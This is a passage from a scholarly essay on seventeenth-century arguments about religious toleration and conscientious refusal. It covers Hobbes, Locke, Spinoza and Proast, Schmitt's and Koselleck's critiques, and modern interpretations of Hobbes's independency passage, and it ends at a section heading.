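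Locke's position was milder than Hobbes's, however, because he applied it only to indifferent things. If a law commanded something that God forbids, the subject could refuse but had to bear the punishment. This rule would not have allowed a Christian to deny Christ. Locke took it from the theologian Robert Sanderson, and it resembles the passive obedience that Clarendon later defended.

The rule could work only if people agreed about which things were indifferent, and they did not. Some considered kneeling at communion indifferent, while others thought it came close to worshipping the bread. Bagshaw also pointed out that if the church could impose any ceremony it found decent, it could bring back holy oil and exorcism, and English Protestants would have no ground for refusing them.

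### Spinoza on worship and speech

Spinoza published his *Theological-Political Treatise* anonymously in 1670. In chapter 19 he insists as firmly as Hobbes that the sovereign has authority over all outward worship. He leaves inward worship to each person because nobody can hand over his own power of judging.

Spinoza thought subjects lost little by this. He held that true religion consists of justice and charity, and that baptism and the Lord's Supper are only outward signs of belonging to a church. In his view, a Christian living where the law forbids these rites can give them up and still be blessed. His example is Japan, where Dutch merchants abstained from all outward worship on the orders of their East India Company.

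Joining in another religion's ceremonies is harder to excuse than giving up one's own, and Spinoza deals with this harder case in chapter 16. He says that people may resolve to suffer anything rather than submit to a pagan ruler, but that once they have submitted they must obey him, unless God has exempted them by a revelation that is certain. Daniel's three companions, whom Bramhall had used against Hobbes, refused to obey Nebuchadnezzar because, Spinoza says, they had no doubt that God would help them. He thinks the other Jews in Babylon were right to obey. He treats Eleazar, the martyr whom Persons had cited, as a patriot who wanted to encourage his people not to surrender their rights to the Greeks when their country had not yet wholly fallen.

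Spinoza gives the subject little more freedom of worship than Hobbes does, but much more freedom of speech. He argues in chapter 20 that people who form a state give up the right to act on their own decisions, but not the right to reason and judge. A citizen who thinks a law unreasonable may say so and ask the sovereign to repeal it, as long as he obeys it in the meantime and does not stir up hatred against the government. The sovereign may still forbid opinions that would dissolve the state if people accepted them, such as that nobody need keep his promises.

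Hobbes had treated speech as one more bodily act that the law could direct. Spinoza says that even experienced people cannot keep quiet, so a government that tries to control speech will fail. He exaggerates, because frightened people often keep quiet. His better argument is that such laws do damage when they succeed. If people must daily say what they do not think, they get used to deceit, and the state loses the good faith on which it depends. The laws also burden mainly honest people, because flatterers find them easy to obey.

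### Locke's argument in 1689

Locke had changed his mind by 1667. In an essay he wrote that year but did not publish, he said that "in religious worship nothing is indifferent", because the worshipper does not regard any part of it as indifferent. Mark Goldie, who edited Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration and Other Writings* (2010), thinks the reasons for the change are still unclear. Locke had recently joined the circle of Lord Ashley, a politician who favoured toleration. He had also visited Cleves in Germany, where he was surprised to find Lutherans, Calvinists and Catholics worshipping openly and living in peace.

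Locke wrote the *Letter Concerning Toleration* in Latin in Holland in 1685, just after Louis XIV had withdrawn toleration from French Protestants, and it appeared in 1689. He starts from the claim that people form a commonwealth to protect what he calls civil interests, meaning life, liberty, health and possessions. He argues that saving souls is not one of its purposes, and that a ruler is not equipped to do it, because laws work by penalties, and losing his estate does not show a man that his doctrine is false. A ruler may try to persuade people, as anyone else may.

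Hobbes could agree with most of this without giving up his own position. The ruler he advises makes people kneel to keep the peace rather than to save them, and kneeling serves that purpose whatever they think. Locke had taken much the same view in 1660.

Locke needs another premise to limit such a ruler, namely that worship offered against one's belief offends God. He says that people who offer God worship they think displeases him add hypocrisy and contempt of God to their other sins. A man may grow rich by a trade he dislikes or recover by a remedy he distrusts, but, Locke says, "I cannot be saved by a religion that I distrust". People would therefore be foolish to let a ruler decide how they worship, because he might order worship that would damn them. Rulers have only the authority that people could reasonably give them, so they have none over worship.

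Hobbes rejects the premise that such worship offends God. In *Leviathan* compelled worship is the sovereign's act, or a sign of fear and not of honour, so the subject has nothing to answer for. If that is right, people can safely let the sovereign control their worship, and Locke's conclusion does not follow. The disagreement is about what God minds. Locke mostly asserts his view, as though no Christian would deny it, and never mentions Naaman in the *Letter*. Persons had at least argued for the same premise from Romans 14 and tried to explain Naaman away. (Locke was unwilling to tolerate Catholics who thought the pope could depose kings, and would not have enjoyed the comparison.)

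The premise also protects some people better than others. Suppose Hobbes has convinced a man that God does not mind if he recites a creed he disbelieves, and the man recites it. Locke says that doing so will hinder the man's salvation. But Locke also thinks that God values sincerity, and it is hard to see contempt of God in someone who sincerely believes he is giving no offence. The argument is much stronger for a parishioner who thinks that kneeling is idolatry, because if he kneels he does what he believes God hates.

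Locke's further argument does not assume that force is useless. Princes disagree about religion as much as about everything else. If everyone had to follow his prince, only one country would be on the road to heaven, and people would owe their salvation to where they were born. Hobbes has an answer, at least for Christian countries, because every Christian prince allows the one belief that Hobbes considers necessary for salvation. Locke came to think, in *The Reasonableness of Christianity* (1695), that the Gospel required only that belief, but he did not conclude that a ruler could safely choose people's ceremonies.

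In the *Letter*, Locke also answers his own early tracts, now arguing that indifferent things leave the ruler's control when people bring them into worship. If washing infants prevents disease, a ruler may order parents to wash them, but not to baptize them. A man who may kill his own calf at home may also burn it as a sacrifice. But if disease has thinned the herds, the ruler may forbid everyone to kill calves for any purpose, because that law concerns cattle, not religion.

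Hobbes could have replied that uniform worship prevents civil war just as a ban on slaughter prevents a shortage of meat. Locke had agreed in 1660 that uniformity kept the peace, but by 1689 he thought that people fought because rulers persecuted them. The English civil war offered evidence for both opinions, since the Scottish prayer book helped to start it and unlicensed preachers helped to keep it going. Even if Hobbes was right about the war, it would not follow that a ruler could order someone to join in a particular ceremony. Locke lets a ruler forbid conduct that harms the public, whatever its religious meaning, but not prescribe a way of worshipping God.

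### Proast and indirect force

Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, answered the *Letter* in 1690. He agreed that force cannot by itself produce belief, but he thought it could do so "indirectly". In his view, most people inherit their religion, never examine it and refuse to listen to arguments against it. A moderate penalty may make them listen, and the arguments, rather than the penalty, then change their minds.

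Proast's claim is plausible. A man fined every Sunday may eventually read the vicar's pamphlet to learn the reasons for the fine. Hobbes had also listed "correction" among the natural means by which people come to faith. If Proast is right, Locke cannot say that penalties have no effect on belief.

Locke replied at length, in two more letters and part of another. His best point was that Proast wanted to make people think, but the law punished them for dissenting. It would fine a Quaker who had studied the question for ten years but not a churchgoer who had never thought about it. If a dissenter gave in and went to church, the penalties would stop, whether or not he had read anything.

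Locke also denied that force is lawful just because it sometimes helps. A sword thrust had once saved a man's life by chance, by opening an abscess, but Locke argued that this did not make stabbing people justifiable surgery. Proast wanted only rulers who had the true religion to use force, but any ruler could use his argument because, as Locke had said in the *Letter*, "every prince is orthodox to himself". Louis XIV, for example, thought he was bringing French Protestants to the truth.

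According to Goldie, some modern interpreters think that Proast got the better of Locke. Proast did show that Locke went too far in saying that penalties cannot help to change minds. But he did not justify England's existing laws, and he did not answer Locke's claim that reluctant worship offends God. A dissenter who goes to church to avoid the fine is worshipping against his belief while he reconsiders it.

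### Jeremy Taylor and the short creed

Jeremy Taylor, a chaplain to Charles I, had defended toleration in *Liberty of Prophesying* (1647), whose title refers to the freedom to interpret Scripture. Okada (2022), in *Taylor and Hobbes on toleration*, finds several features that Taylor shared with Hobbes but with few other defenders of toleration. Both reduced the necessary creed to belief in Christ, and they cited almost entirely the same biblical passages in support. Both also thought that how much to tolerate was a question of policy, which rulers should decide by considering public peace.

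Taylor applied this generously, and was even willing to consider tolerating Anabaptists and Catholics. But he did not accept "weak consciences" as grounds for exempting people from a law. Real scruples cannot be legally distinguished from feigned ones, so both have to be treated alike. He thought a weak conscience in this context means only "a dislike of the law upon a contrary persuasion", a definition Hobbes could have written.

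Okada suggests that the two men may have influenced each other, and that Hobbes's early books perhaps helped shape Taylor's. The similarity makes this possible, but anyone looking for a short creed in the New Testament would probably have found the same verses.

Hobbes used the creed to persuade subjects to obey, while Taylor used it to persuade rulers not to punish people for their opinions on matters outside it. Both conclusions are reasonable, because if kneeling has nothing to do with salvation, the parishioner has little reason to refuse it and the king has little reason to insist on it unless public order requires it.

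### Whether Locke was answering Hobbes

Locke never argued openly with Hobbes, and when critics accused him of borrowing from Hobbes, he said he had not read him closely. Stanton and Stuart-Buttle (2024), in *Hobbes, Locke, and the Christian Commonwealth*, cite the historian Felix Waldmann's count of thirteen direct references to Hobbes in all Locke's writings, only two of which show that Locke had read him at first hand. In 2021 Waldmann published a memoir in which Locke's friend James Tyrrell describes the young Locke as an obsessive reader of *Leviathan*. Stanton and Stuart-Buttle are not much impressed by it, saying that few scholars ever doubted that Locke had read the book, and that Tyrrell, who was old and resentful when he wrote, does not help identify the passages in Locke that respond to it.

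They think Locke replied to Hobbes by keeping silent. Hobbes devoted the third part of *Leviathan* to a Christian commonwealth, in which the sovereign governs the church. Locke described the whole of civil government in the second of his *Two Treatises* without discussing the church, because he did not think governing the church was the state's business. In the *Letter* he says that "there is absolutely no such thing, under the Gospel, as a Christian commonwealth".

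That sentence certainly contradicts Hobbes. But it also contradicts most English bishops, and silence is poor evidence of which opponent a writer had in mind. Locke's own tracts of 1660 were a nearer target, and he would have needed to answer them even if he had never read *Leviathan*. Champion, in *'Private is in secret free'*, stresses instead what the two men had in common, above all their hostility to clergymen who used doctrine to gain power. That is one reason some scholars now count Hobbes as Locke's ally, as Sreedhar recounts in *Rethinking Hobbes and Locke on Toleration*. But Hobbes and Locke gave almost opposite advice to a subject whose ruler ordered him to worship falsely.

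### Conform, object or refuse

Suppose the law requires a Baptist weaver to kneel at communion in his parish church, and he thinks that kneeling there is idolatry. Hobbes would tell him to kneel and believe what he likes. Locke in 1660 would have said the same, provided that kneeling really was indifferent.

Spinoza would also have him kneel, but would let him tell the government that the law is bad. This would not satisfy Persons, but it would help the learned men whom Hobbes expected to show their reluctance. They could explain themselves, whereas Hobbes let the sovereign forbid them to speak.

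Bagshaw would have let the weaver watch the service, but not take part in a ceremony he doubted. The later Locke says that a subject should not do what his conscience tells him is unlawful, and should accept the punishment. A civil law still binds him when he disagrees with it, but a law about worship does not, because the ruler had no authority to make it. Locke is less clear about whether the subject must submit for ever to the penalty for breaking such a law. He warns that people persecuted for their religion will eventually think it lawful to meet force with force. He says that only God can judge between ruler and subjects if they disagree about whether a law is within the ruler's authority. Hobbes would have considered this a return to the condition that people had set up a sovereign to escape.

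The Toleration Act of 1689 let most Protestant dissenters worship in their own meeting houses, so the weaver no longer had to choose. But the Test Acts still barred people from public office unless they took communion in the Church of England, and some dissenters took it just to qualify. In 1698 Daniel Defoe, a dissenter himself, accused them of playing "Bo-peep with God Almighty". They could not claim Naaman's liberty as Hobbes had explained it, because nobody had threatened them with death or great bodily punishment. Most could instead say that they thought the Anglican service imperfect but not idolatrous, in which case even Locke had no reason to tell them to stay away.

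## Inner freedom as a flaw in the state or a form of toleration

Hobbes and Locke agreed that no ruler can force people to believe, but drew opposite conclusions about worship. Some twentieth-century readers thought Hobbes had exposed the state to its enemies by leaving people their private beliefs. Others thought he had gone further towards letting people worship as they liked than his reputation suggests.

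### Schmitt on the private reservation

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist, joined the Nazi party in 1933 and defended the new regime in print. In 1936 an SS newspaper attacked him as an opportunist, and he lost most of his influence. Two years later he published *The Leviathan in the State Theory of Thomas Hobbes*.

Schmitt was troubled by chapter 37 of *Leviathan*, where the sovereign decides whether a miracle has happened but each subject may doubt it in his heart. He admired the power this gives the sovereign. In his view, a ruler who can settle what counts as a miracle has the last word about everything, and no priest can appeal to heaven against him. But he thought Hobbes undermined this power by reserving the subject's private doubt, which Schmitt called the seed of death inside the leviathan. He thought that a state that asks only for outward conformity gives up any claim on what its subjects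 care about most. It keeps order as a machine does, while they form their real convictions elsewhere. In time they come to value the private sphere above the public one, and judge the state by standards they have formed there. Schmitt traced this process into the nineteenth century, when parties, trade unions and churches used the freedoms of the liberal state to gain control of it without taking responsibility for governing.

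Without the imagery, this is a claim about loyalty, and Hobbes gives it some support. In *Behemoth* he says that the power of the mighty has no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people. If all a king's subjects say what he wants but none believes it, his soldiers don't believe it either. Clarendon saw the same danger and warned that a king who made people renounce Christ aloud could expect only verbal affection.

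It is less clear what Schmitt thought Hobbes should have done instead. Hobbes thought no ruler could command private belief, so he was not granting a freedom that he could have withheld. A state that demands sincerity as well as obedience gets a profession of sincerity it cannot verify, as Cambridge did when it made Daniel Scargill recant. Private doubt also does little harm to a state until somebody voices it, and Hobbes let the sovereign control speech. So the reservation for private belief could not have destroyed the state unless people also gained the freedom to say what they thought.

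Schmitt's explanation of how they gained it is antisemitic. He says that Spinoza, whom he calls the first liberal Jew, noticed the weak point and reversed Hobbes's priorities, making freedom of thought the principle and public peace only a limit on it. He attributes this reversal to Spinoza's Jewishness. He claims that other Jewish thinkers also weakened the state from within, including Friedrich Julius Stahl, a convert to Protestantism whose Jewish birth name he insists on using. *Maldito Spinoza* (Fernández-Flórez, 2010) sets out the ideological motives for this attack and defends the liberal and democratic side of Spinoza's politics against it.

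The accusation is worthless as history. The Christians Roger Williams and John Milton had argued for open religious dissent well before Spinoza's *Treatise* appeared in 1670, and so had Bagshaw. Spinoza's own argument, that people cannot give up their power of judging or keep quiet about their judgments, applies to everyone.

Readers still disagree about whether Schmitt was blaming Hobbes for stopping short of a total state or hinting at criticism of the Nazi state. Beiner, in *Civil Religion* (2010), finds that the philosophical standpoint of Schmitt's book is blurred and that its hostility to liberalism is clearest in its hateful outbursts. This makes it difficult to treat the antisemitism as an ugly addition to an otherwise lucid argument.

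Schmitt later wrote about Hobbes in a very different tone. In a 1965 essay, available in English as Endnotes' *Remarks And Notes On Recent Interpretations Of Leviathan*, he says that nobody has shown better "how a thinking person preserves his inner freedom" amid the terror of religious civil war. He adds that Hobbes saw churches and prophets as a greater threat to individual freedom than the state. Schmitt describes his own 1938 book as a preliminary sketch of the leviathan's history as a symbol.

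One of the books he was reviewing, by the theologian Dietrich Braun, makes almost the opposite complaint to the one he had made in 1938. Braun accuses Hobbes of using preachers to instil obedience to the state in people's consciences. Braun's reading is closer to the text, since Hobbes wanted the state to win its subjects' convictions by teaching, although it could not command belief.

Leo Strauss, a Jewish philosopher who had left Germany in 1932, had suggested a more likely weakness in Hobbes's state than private belief. Storme's *Théologie politique contre liberté de conscience individuelle* describes a long-distance dialogue between Strauss and Schmitt from 1930 to 1938, partly about Hobbes. In 1932 Strauss had called Hobbes the founder of liberalism because Hobbes begins from the individual's right to life, which the state cannot cancel. This right allows a subject to act against the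 sovereign by resisting his executioner, while the freedom to doubt a miracle privately does not.

### Koselleck on criticism and crisis

The historian Reinhart Koselleck, who knew Schmitt and learned from him, gave the argument its most influential later form. His *Kritik und Krise* began as a doctoral thesis, which Escudier dates to 1954 in *The endless "crisis" of modernity*. The title expresses the claim that criticism produced the crisis. *Kritik und Krise de Reinhart Koselleck* (2024) points out that the title of the French translation, which means "the reign of criticism", omits this claim.

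Koselleck thought the absolutist state was the right answer to the wars of religion, and he took Hobbes as its chief theorist. The state ended the fighting by removing conscience from politics. People obeyed as subjects and kept their moral judgment for private life. Eurozine's *Critique and crisis* explains that this left people a space to practise religion and reflect as they chose, which could also be used for criticism, though nobody had yet thought to do so.

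In the eighteenth century, members of Masonic lodges and the wider public of readers and writers began to use this inner freedom to judge their rulers by moral standards, while insisting that they were not engaged in politics. Because they had no share in governing, they never had to choose between bad alternatives, and they came to see every compromise as a crime. Koselleck thought this attitude helped bring on the French Revolution, and with it a return of the civil war that the state had ended. Schmitt had also mentioned secret societies, but Koselleck makes them and the men of letters central and, unlike Schmitt, does not blame the change on Jews.

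Several of Koselleck's critics have focused on the origins of his argument. Galindo Hervás, in *El antiliberalismo como clave de la obra de Koselleck*, traces his hostility to liberalism to Schmitt and considers that hostility the key to all his work. Kellerer (2024), in *Reinhart Koselleck. Critique rationaliste du rationalisme critique ou stratège de l'hégémonie culturelle*, argues that he used the new right's strategy of trying to change a culture's assumptions before seeking power. These are good reasons to read him warily, but they do not show that he was wrong about the eighteenth century.

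A more direct reply is that private free thought was not the main cause of either Louis XVI's or Charles I's difficulties. Andersen (2023), in *Hont and Koselleck on the Crisis of Authority*, reads the historian István Hont's later work as a response to Koselleck's view that the modern crisis was one of political authority. Hont was interested in public debt and rivalry between states, and both matter here. Louis XVI summoned the Estates General because he was running out of money, as Charles I had summoned Parliament in 1640.

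Koselleck's evidence is also consistent with a conclusion he did not draw. If the critics were irresponsible because they were shut out of government and had to meet in secret, letting them speak openly and take part might have made them more responsible. The same reasoning applies to a forbidden congregation, which a ruler can watch and answer more easily if it meets openly.

### Three knots on Christian liberty

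Later readers most often cite a passage in the last chapter of *Leviathan* as evidence that Hobbes favoured toleration. There he describes the early history of the church as the tying of three knots. The first Christians obeyed the apostles out of reverence, and their words and actions were subject only to the civil power. Then the presbyters began to agree on what to teach and to shun anyone who would not follow it. Next, some presbyters became bishops over the others, and finally the bishop of Rome gained authority over the rest.

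England had untied the knots in reverse order. Elizabeth ended the pope's power, and the Presbyterians brought down the bishops but soon lost their own power. Hobbes says this returned the English to "the independency of the primitive Christians", who could follow Paul, Cephas (Peter) or Apollos, "every man as he liketh best". He thinks this is "perhaps the best" arrangement, provided there is no contention and people do not measure Christ's doctrine by their affection for the minister who preaches it. Paul had rebuked the Corinthians for judging doctrine this way when they split into parties named after their teachers.

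Hobbes gives two reasons. The first is that "there ought to be no power over the consciences of men" except that of the word of God, which produces faith as God chooses. The second is that clergymen who see danger in every small error cannot reasonably ask a man to follow someone else's judgment, or a majority's. Following either would be little better than staking his salvation on a coin toss, which Hobbes calls "cross and pile".

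Hobbes addressed both reasons to the clergy, though a parishioner ordered to use a prayer book he thinks idolatrous could also put them to the king. In the next sentence Hobbes says that "those teachers" should not resent losing their ancient authority, and he has already said that the first Christians' words and actions were subject to the civil power. Those Christians were independent of bishops and synods, but nothing in the passage makes a congregation independent of the sovereign. A sovereign who allowed this variety could presumably end it.

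Hobbes left the passage out of the Latin version of 1668. The bishops had returned by then, restoring the power that was the second knot in his story.

### Ryan, Tuck and Curley

In 1904 Leslie Stephen quoted the passage without its conditions to argue that Hobbes favoured complete toleration. Bejan notes that few people followed him until the 1980s, when the philosopher Alan Ryan made the more modest claim that Hobbes was more tolerant than his readers had supposed.

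According to Edwin Curley's *Hobbes and the Cause of Religious Toleration* (2007), Ryan's argument, which does not depend on chapter 47, rests on the sovereign's reason for imposing uniformity. A persecutor who wants to save souls has reason to continue until everyone believes correctly, but Hobbes's sovereign wants peace and can ignore any opinion that does not threaten it. Curley adds that Hobbes tells rulers in the *Elements* to prohibit nothing without necessity, and in *Leviathan* counts a law as good only if the people need it.

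A Baptist shoemaker in London in 1651 might think that baptizing infants is worthless, and want to hold meetings, baptize adults in the river and tell his neighbours why. On Ryan's reading, a sensible sovereign would let him, unless he was likely to cause trouble. His freedom would then depend on whether the government expected trouble from him, and a government that has just survived a civil war may expect it from almost anyone.

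In 1990 Richard Tuck made the much stronger claim that *Leviathan* defends toleration, whereas *De Cive* had defended religious repression. He considered the independency passage the most passionate plea for toleration in *Leviathan*. He also relied on works written between 1666 and 1670, in which Hobbes argues that English law had provided no basis for prosecuting heresy since Parliament abolished the Court of High Commission. Locke was beginning to defend toleration in the same years, so Tuck concluded that the two philosophers were on the same side.

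Hobbes had a motive for opposing heresy trials. His friend John Aubrey says that Hobbes heard some bishops wanted to burn him, and that he burned some of his papers in case they were searched. But "perhaps the best", qualified by two conditions, is not passionate, and someone can oppose punishing heretics without supporting a right to open a Baptist chapel.

Curley takes a middle position. He thinks the English *Leviathan* supports toleration more than it appears to, but on the whole less than the Latin edition does. In the appendix to the Latin edition, Hobbes says that Christians should search for salvation in the Scriptures at their own risk, not someone else's. He also cites the parable in which a farmer lets weeds grow among the wheat until harvest, and infers that God should punish heresy at the last judgment. Curley thinks Hobbes probably cut the independency passage because after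 1660 it looked too much like support for Cromwell. If so, the cut isn't evidence that Hobbes had become less tolerant.

The appendix also contains evidence for the other side. As Bejan points out, Hobbes explains there that Constantine and later emperors punished heretics to prevent Christians, especially soldiers, from forming factions and killing one another. The two statements are compatible if a ruler may punish heretics for endangering the peace but not for being wrong. This reading supports Ryan's account better than Tuck's, and it would not protect the shoemaker if his preaching started a riot.

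Curley also thinks that Hobbes served toleration by attacking the clergy, since a powerful clergy has strong reasons to suppress its rivals. When he presented the argument in Washington, Mary Keys replied that the Catholic Church had helped to end communist rule in Poland. Her example is a good one because the Poles were oppressed by their own sovereign. Hobbes would free the shoemaker from the bishops and the Presbyterians, but he would also remove any church strong enough to protect him from the government.

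Curley also argues that a one-line creed leaves little to persecute people for. In 1965 Schmitt had read the creed as allowing each Christian sovereign to settle the rest of his country's religion by decree, and had denied that Hobbes meant it as neutral ground for all the churches. Hobbes's rules for outward worship support Schmitt's reading, although a ruler who accepted the short creed would have no reason to think he was saving anyone by force.

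### Collins and Abizadeh on the Independents

In the 1650s an English reader would have connected "independency" with the party of the Independents, Protestants who thought each congregation should govern itself and choose its own minister. In 1650 Parliament repealed the penalties for not attending the parish church, but it also passed an act against blasphemy. The Independents disagreed among themselves. Some wanted a national church of self-governing congregations supervised by magistrates, while Williams and Milton wanted to separate church and state.

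Jeffrey Collins argued in 2005 that Hobbes meant to endorse the first kind. In Bejan's summary, Collins calls the passage a carefully structured conclusion but warns against treating it as a simple endorsement of toleration. These Independents attracted Hobbes because they put the state in charge. Under Cromwell, committees of laymen and clergy examined anyone who wanted a publicly funded ministry post, much as *Leviathan* recommends. Hobbes told Wallis in 1657 that if the sovereign commanded him to teach *Leviathan* from the pulpit, he would be as much a minister as Wallis. On Collins's reading, the shoemaker could attend a state-approved congregation but might have to pass an examination before leading one.

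Collins himself reports an awkward piece of evidence. The manuscript of *Leviathan* that Hobbes presented to the future Charles II contains two references to the Independents that he left out of the printed book. One accuses them, along with the Presbyterians, of teaching people that sovereignty can be divided. Noel Malcolm, who edited *Leviathan*, thinks the passage in chapter 47 looks like a last-minute adjustment to please the new rulers. Clarendon had suspected the same. The manuscript shows that Hobbes adapted what he said about the Independents to his readers, but not which readers were getting his real opinion.

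Arash Abizadeh replied in 2013 that Collins had played down the Independents' tolerance, which is what Hobbes praises in chapter 47. Abizadeh's own solution depends on the meaning of "public". In chapter 31 Hobbes requires uniformity only in the worship that the commonwealth performs as one person. Other worship can therefore be private even if a hundred people attend it and their neighbours know. Abizadeh compares this with the Dutch Republic, where members of forbidden churches met in ordinary-looking buildings and the authorities pretended not to notice.

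This reading gives the shoemaker the most freedom while still taking the rule of uniformity seriously. He could hold his meetings as long as nobody mistook them for the worship of the commonwealth. The reading also removes an apparent contradiction between chapters 31 and 47. But Hobbes says in chapter 31 that private worship in the sight of others is always restrained by law or opinion. Abizadeh shows that a Hobbesian sovereign can permit open dissent, but Hobbes also leaves that sovereign free to close the meetings whenever it seems prudent.

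### Bejan on keeping quiet

Bejan starts from the two conditions, which both sides had mostly ignored or cut from their quotations. She thinks Hobbes was willing to allow different congregations if their members kept quiet about their differences, an ideal she calls "difference without disagreement".

Her evidence is what Hobbes says about insult. He made it a law of nature that nobody should show hatred or contempt for another person, and in *De Cive* he wrote that "the mere act of disagreement is offensive", because it implies that the other person is mistaken. Someone who disagrees on many points is in effect calling the other a fool. In religious disputes, people also take offence on God's behalf. Hobbes therefore wanted the sovereign to license preachers, examine their doctrines and restrain attempts at conversion, since asking them to argue more politely would not be enough.

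Bejan also answers the suspicion that Hobbes was only flattering the new government. In the conclusion of *Leviathan*, a few pages after the independency passage, Hobbes considers the claim that people with contrary opinions cannot live in lasting friendship. He replies that such friendship is very difficult but not impossible, and that "education and discipline" sometimes achieve it. Bejan takes this reply as a sign that he sincerely hoped people could meet his conditions.

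Bejan's reading separates two freedoms that Locke's followers usually treat as one. The shoemaker may choose which minister to hear, but Hobbes says nothing in the passage about the minister's freedom to look for hearers. Bejan acknowledges that a congregation that cannot advertise itself will have trouble gathering, and that preachers who have all passed the same examination may differ little.

She perhaps makes Hobbes's hostility to preaching more uniform than it was. In chapter 27 he says a man who comes from the Indies to persuade the English to adopt a new religion may be justly punished, partly because he does what he would not approve in someone else. But in chapter 46 Hobbes imagines himself among the idolaters of America, and asks why he should wait for orders from Rome before preaching Christ to them. If the state has not forbidden him to preach, he says, nobody else can. The passages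 seem to apply different rules to the same conduct, but they may be consistent, because Hobbes believed many people in America had no government, and so no sovereign whose religion a missionary could disturb. In that case he condemns only preaching against an established religion, and a sovereign may allow even that.

The harder problem is that worship often expresses disagreement. When the shoemaker baptizes a grown woman whose parents had her christened, he tells the whole parish that her christening did not count, even if he never says a word about it. Hobbes could not easily deny this, because he had argued that Naaman denied God by bowing as much as he would have by speaking. If people can express as much by gestures as by words, a rule of silence about religious differences will also forbid much open worship.

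By the time he wrote *Behemoth*, Hobbes no longer expected people to meet his conditions. One speaker in that dialogue asks whether it would have been better to kill the seditious ministers, perhaps a thousand of them, before they preached, since the war had killed a hundred thousand people. Bejan treats this as the end of Hobbes's experiment with toleration. Yet Curley quotes another remark from *Behemoth*, that suppressing a doctrine "does but unite and exasperate" those who already believe it. Together, the remarks suggest that a ruler should stop preachers before they have followers and be much more careful afterwards. The shoemaker would be in most danger when he began to preach, and safer once he had a congregation.

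## Whether a subject may refuse a command he believes will damn him

Arguments about toleration mostly concern what a prudent ruler would leave alone, so they are little use to a shoemaker whose ruler has ordered him to have his baby christened when he believes that doing so will damn him. Hobbes gives a rule for such cases in chapter 43 of *Leviathan*. A subject who can obey a command without forfeiting eternal life acts unjustly if he disobeys it. If he cannot obey it without being damned, "then it were madness to obey it".

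The second half of the rule seems to permit conscientious refusal. How much it permits depends largely on whether the subject must really be in danger of damnation or need only believe that he is, which Hobbes does not say.

### How chapter 43 narrows the exception

Hobbes argues that the exception never applies to a Christian sovereign's laws. A Christian king already allows the one article of faith necessary for salvation, so obeying him does not endanger his subjects' faith. Salvation also requires obedience to God's laws. Christians do not keep the laws of Moses, and Christ made no new ones, so only the laws of nature remain. The chief of these is to keep our covenants, which means obeying the sovereign we have set up. Hobbes adds that the civil laws contain all the laws of nature, so a subject who obeys a Christian king also obeys God.

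The last step of Hobbes's argument, that a Christian king's laws never conflict with God's, is weak. Hobbes says in chapter 28 that punishing an innocent subject, however lightly, is against the law of nature, and a king can certainly order it. In chapter 22, while discussing whether members of an assembly may record their dissent, he says that a sovereign's command justifies an act as far as the subject is concerned, "though not so always in the sight of God". So a Christian king can order something that God condemns. Hobbes can still say that God will blame the king and not the subject who carries out the order, but that is a different claim from saying that their laws never conflict.

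Hobbes also has an argument that does not depend on what the laws contain. Even if the king has misread Scripture, Hobbes asks, "Shall a private man judge, when the question is of his own obedience?" This is a fair point, since a man who would rather keep his money is a poor judge of whether God forbids him to pay a tax. But the king is also judging his own case when he rules that his order is harmless. Hobbes raises the same objection against several popes at the end of chapter 42, where he dismisses their judgments as void because they gave them "in their own cause". The subjects' covenant explains why the king's ruling settles what they must do, but it does not make him more likely to be right about what will damn them.

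In chapter 29 Hobbes lists, among the diseases of a commonwealth, the doctrine that every private man is judge of good and evil actions. He grants that this is true where no law settles the matter. But if each man also followed his own judgment where a law does settle it, he argues, nobody would dare to obey any further than "shall seem good in his own eyes". Hobbes applies the same reasoning to the clergy. He holds that sin is nothing but breaking the law, so anyone who claims a right to say what is sin is claiming a right to say what is law, and subjects end up with two masters who both expect obedience.

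Hobbes also denies that a subject may plead a promise he has made to God. The Scots who rejected Charles I's prayer book signed a National Covenant in 1638, which many of them regarded as binding them to God as well as to one another. Sheridan (2011), in *Resisting the Scaffold*, quotes Hobbes's reply to such people from chapter 18, that nobody can make a covenant with God except through someone who represents God's person, and that under God this is the sovereign. Hobbes adds that the claim is "so evident a lie" that those who make it know it is false. He offers no evidence for this, and many who signed surely believed their covenant with God was real.

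### Why heavier penalties fail

In chapter 38 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains why subjects who sincerely believe a command will damn them are dangerous. He says a commonwealth cannot stand if anyone but the sovereign can give "greater rewards than life" or inflict punishments greater than death. He is thinking of people who claim to speak for God, though taken literally his statement would rule out any commonwealth whose subjects believe in God. A priest who persuades his congregation that he controls entry to heaven can offer them more than the king can.

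The king's difficulty is easy to put in numbers, though Hobbes does not do so. Suppose a man thinks there is one chance in a hundred that kneeling will damn him, and that damnation would be as bad as dying a thousand times. Kneeling then costs him, on average, a hundredth of a thousand deaths, or ten. If the king hangs people who refuse, refusing costs him one death, so he refuses. In general he will kneel only if

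p × D < d

where p is the chance that kneeling damns him, D is how bad damnation is, and d is how bad the penalty for refusing is. With these numbers the king can still win. He can devise a penalty worse than ten deaths, or he can send a preacher who persuades the man that the chance is only one in ten thousand, which brings the cost of kneeling down to a tenth of a death.

If damnation is infinitely bad, any chance of it, however small, makes the expected loss from obeying infinite. The king can raise the punishment for disobedience from a fine to hanging, or from hanging to slow torture, and the subject will still expect to lose more by obeying. Only a preacher can help the king, by convincing the subject that obeying carries no risk of damnation.

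On Hobbes's argument, if God's chief law is to obey the sovereign, refusing may damn the man too. Both courses then carry an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses cannot show which is worse. The sensible thing is to take the course with the smaller chance of damnation, and to consider the threat of hanging only if the chances are equal. The preacher therefore has to show only that kneeling is safer than refusing. Chapter 43 helps him because its short creed makes kneeling look less dangerous and the law of nature makes refusing look more so.

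Hobbes also tries to make damnation less terrible by arguing in chapter 38 that hell fire is a metaphor. The wicked will rise at the last judgment and suffer on earth, but he finds no text that promises any of them eternal life, so each will eventually die a permanent "second death". Although the fire is everlasting, nobody burns in it for ever. This removes endless torture from the calculation, but it does not make D finite for a man who wants eternal life more than he fears pain, because he still loses something that has no end.

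Repentance also complicates the subject's decision. In chapter 43 Hobbes says that anyone who truly repents of his transgressions has all the obedience God asks of him. A frightened man might therefore kneel in church and repent afterwards, as Calvin had told the weak to do. But Hobbes says that repentance implies turning away from the sin, and the law will require the man to return to church the following week.

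### Lloyd on interests stronger than the fear of death

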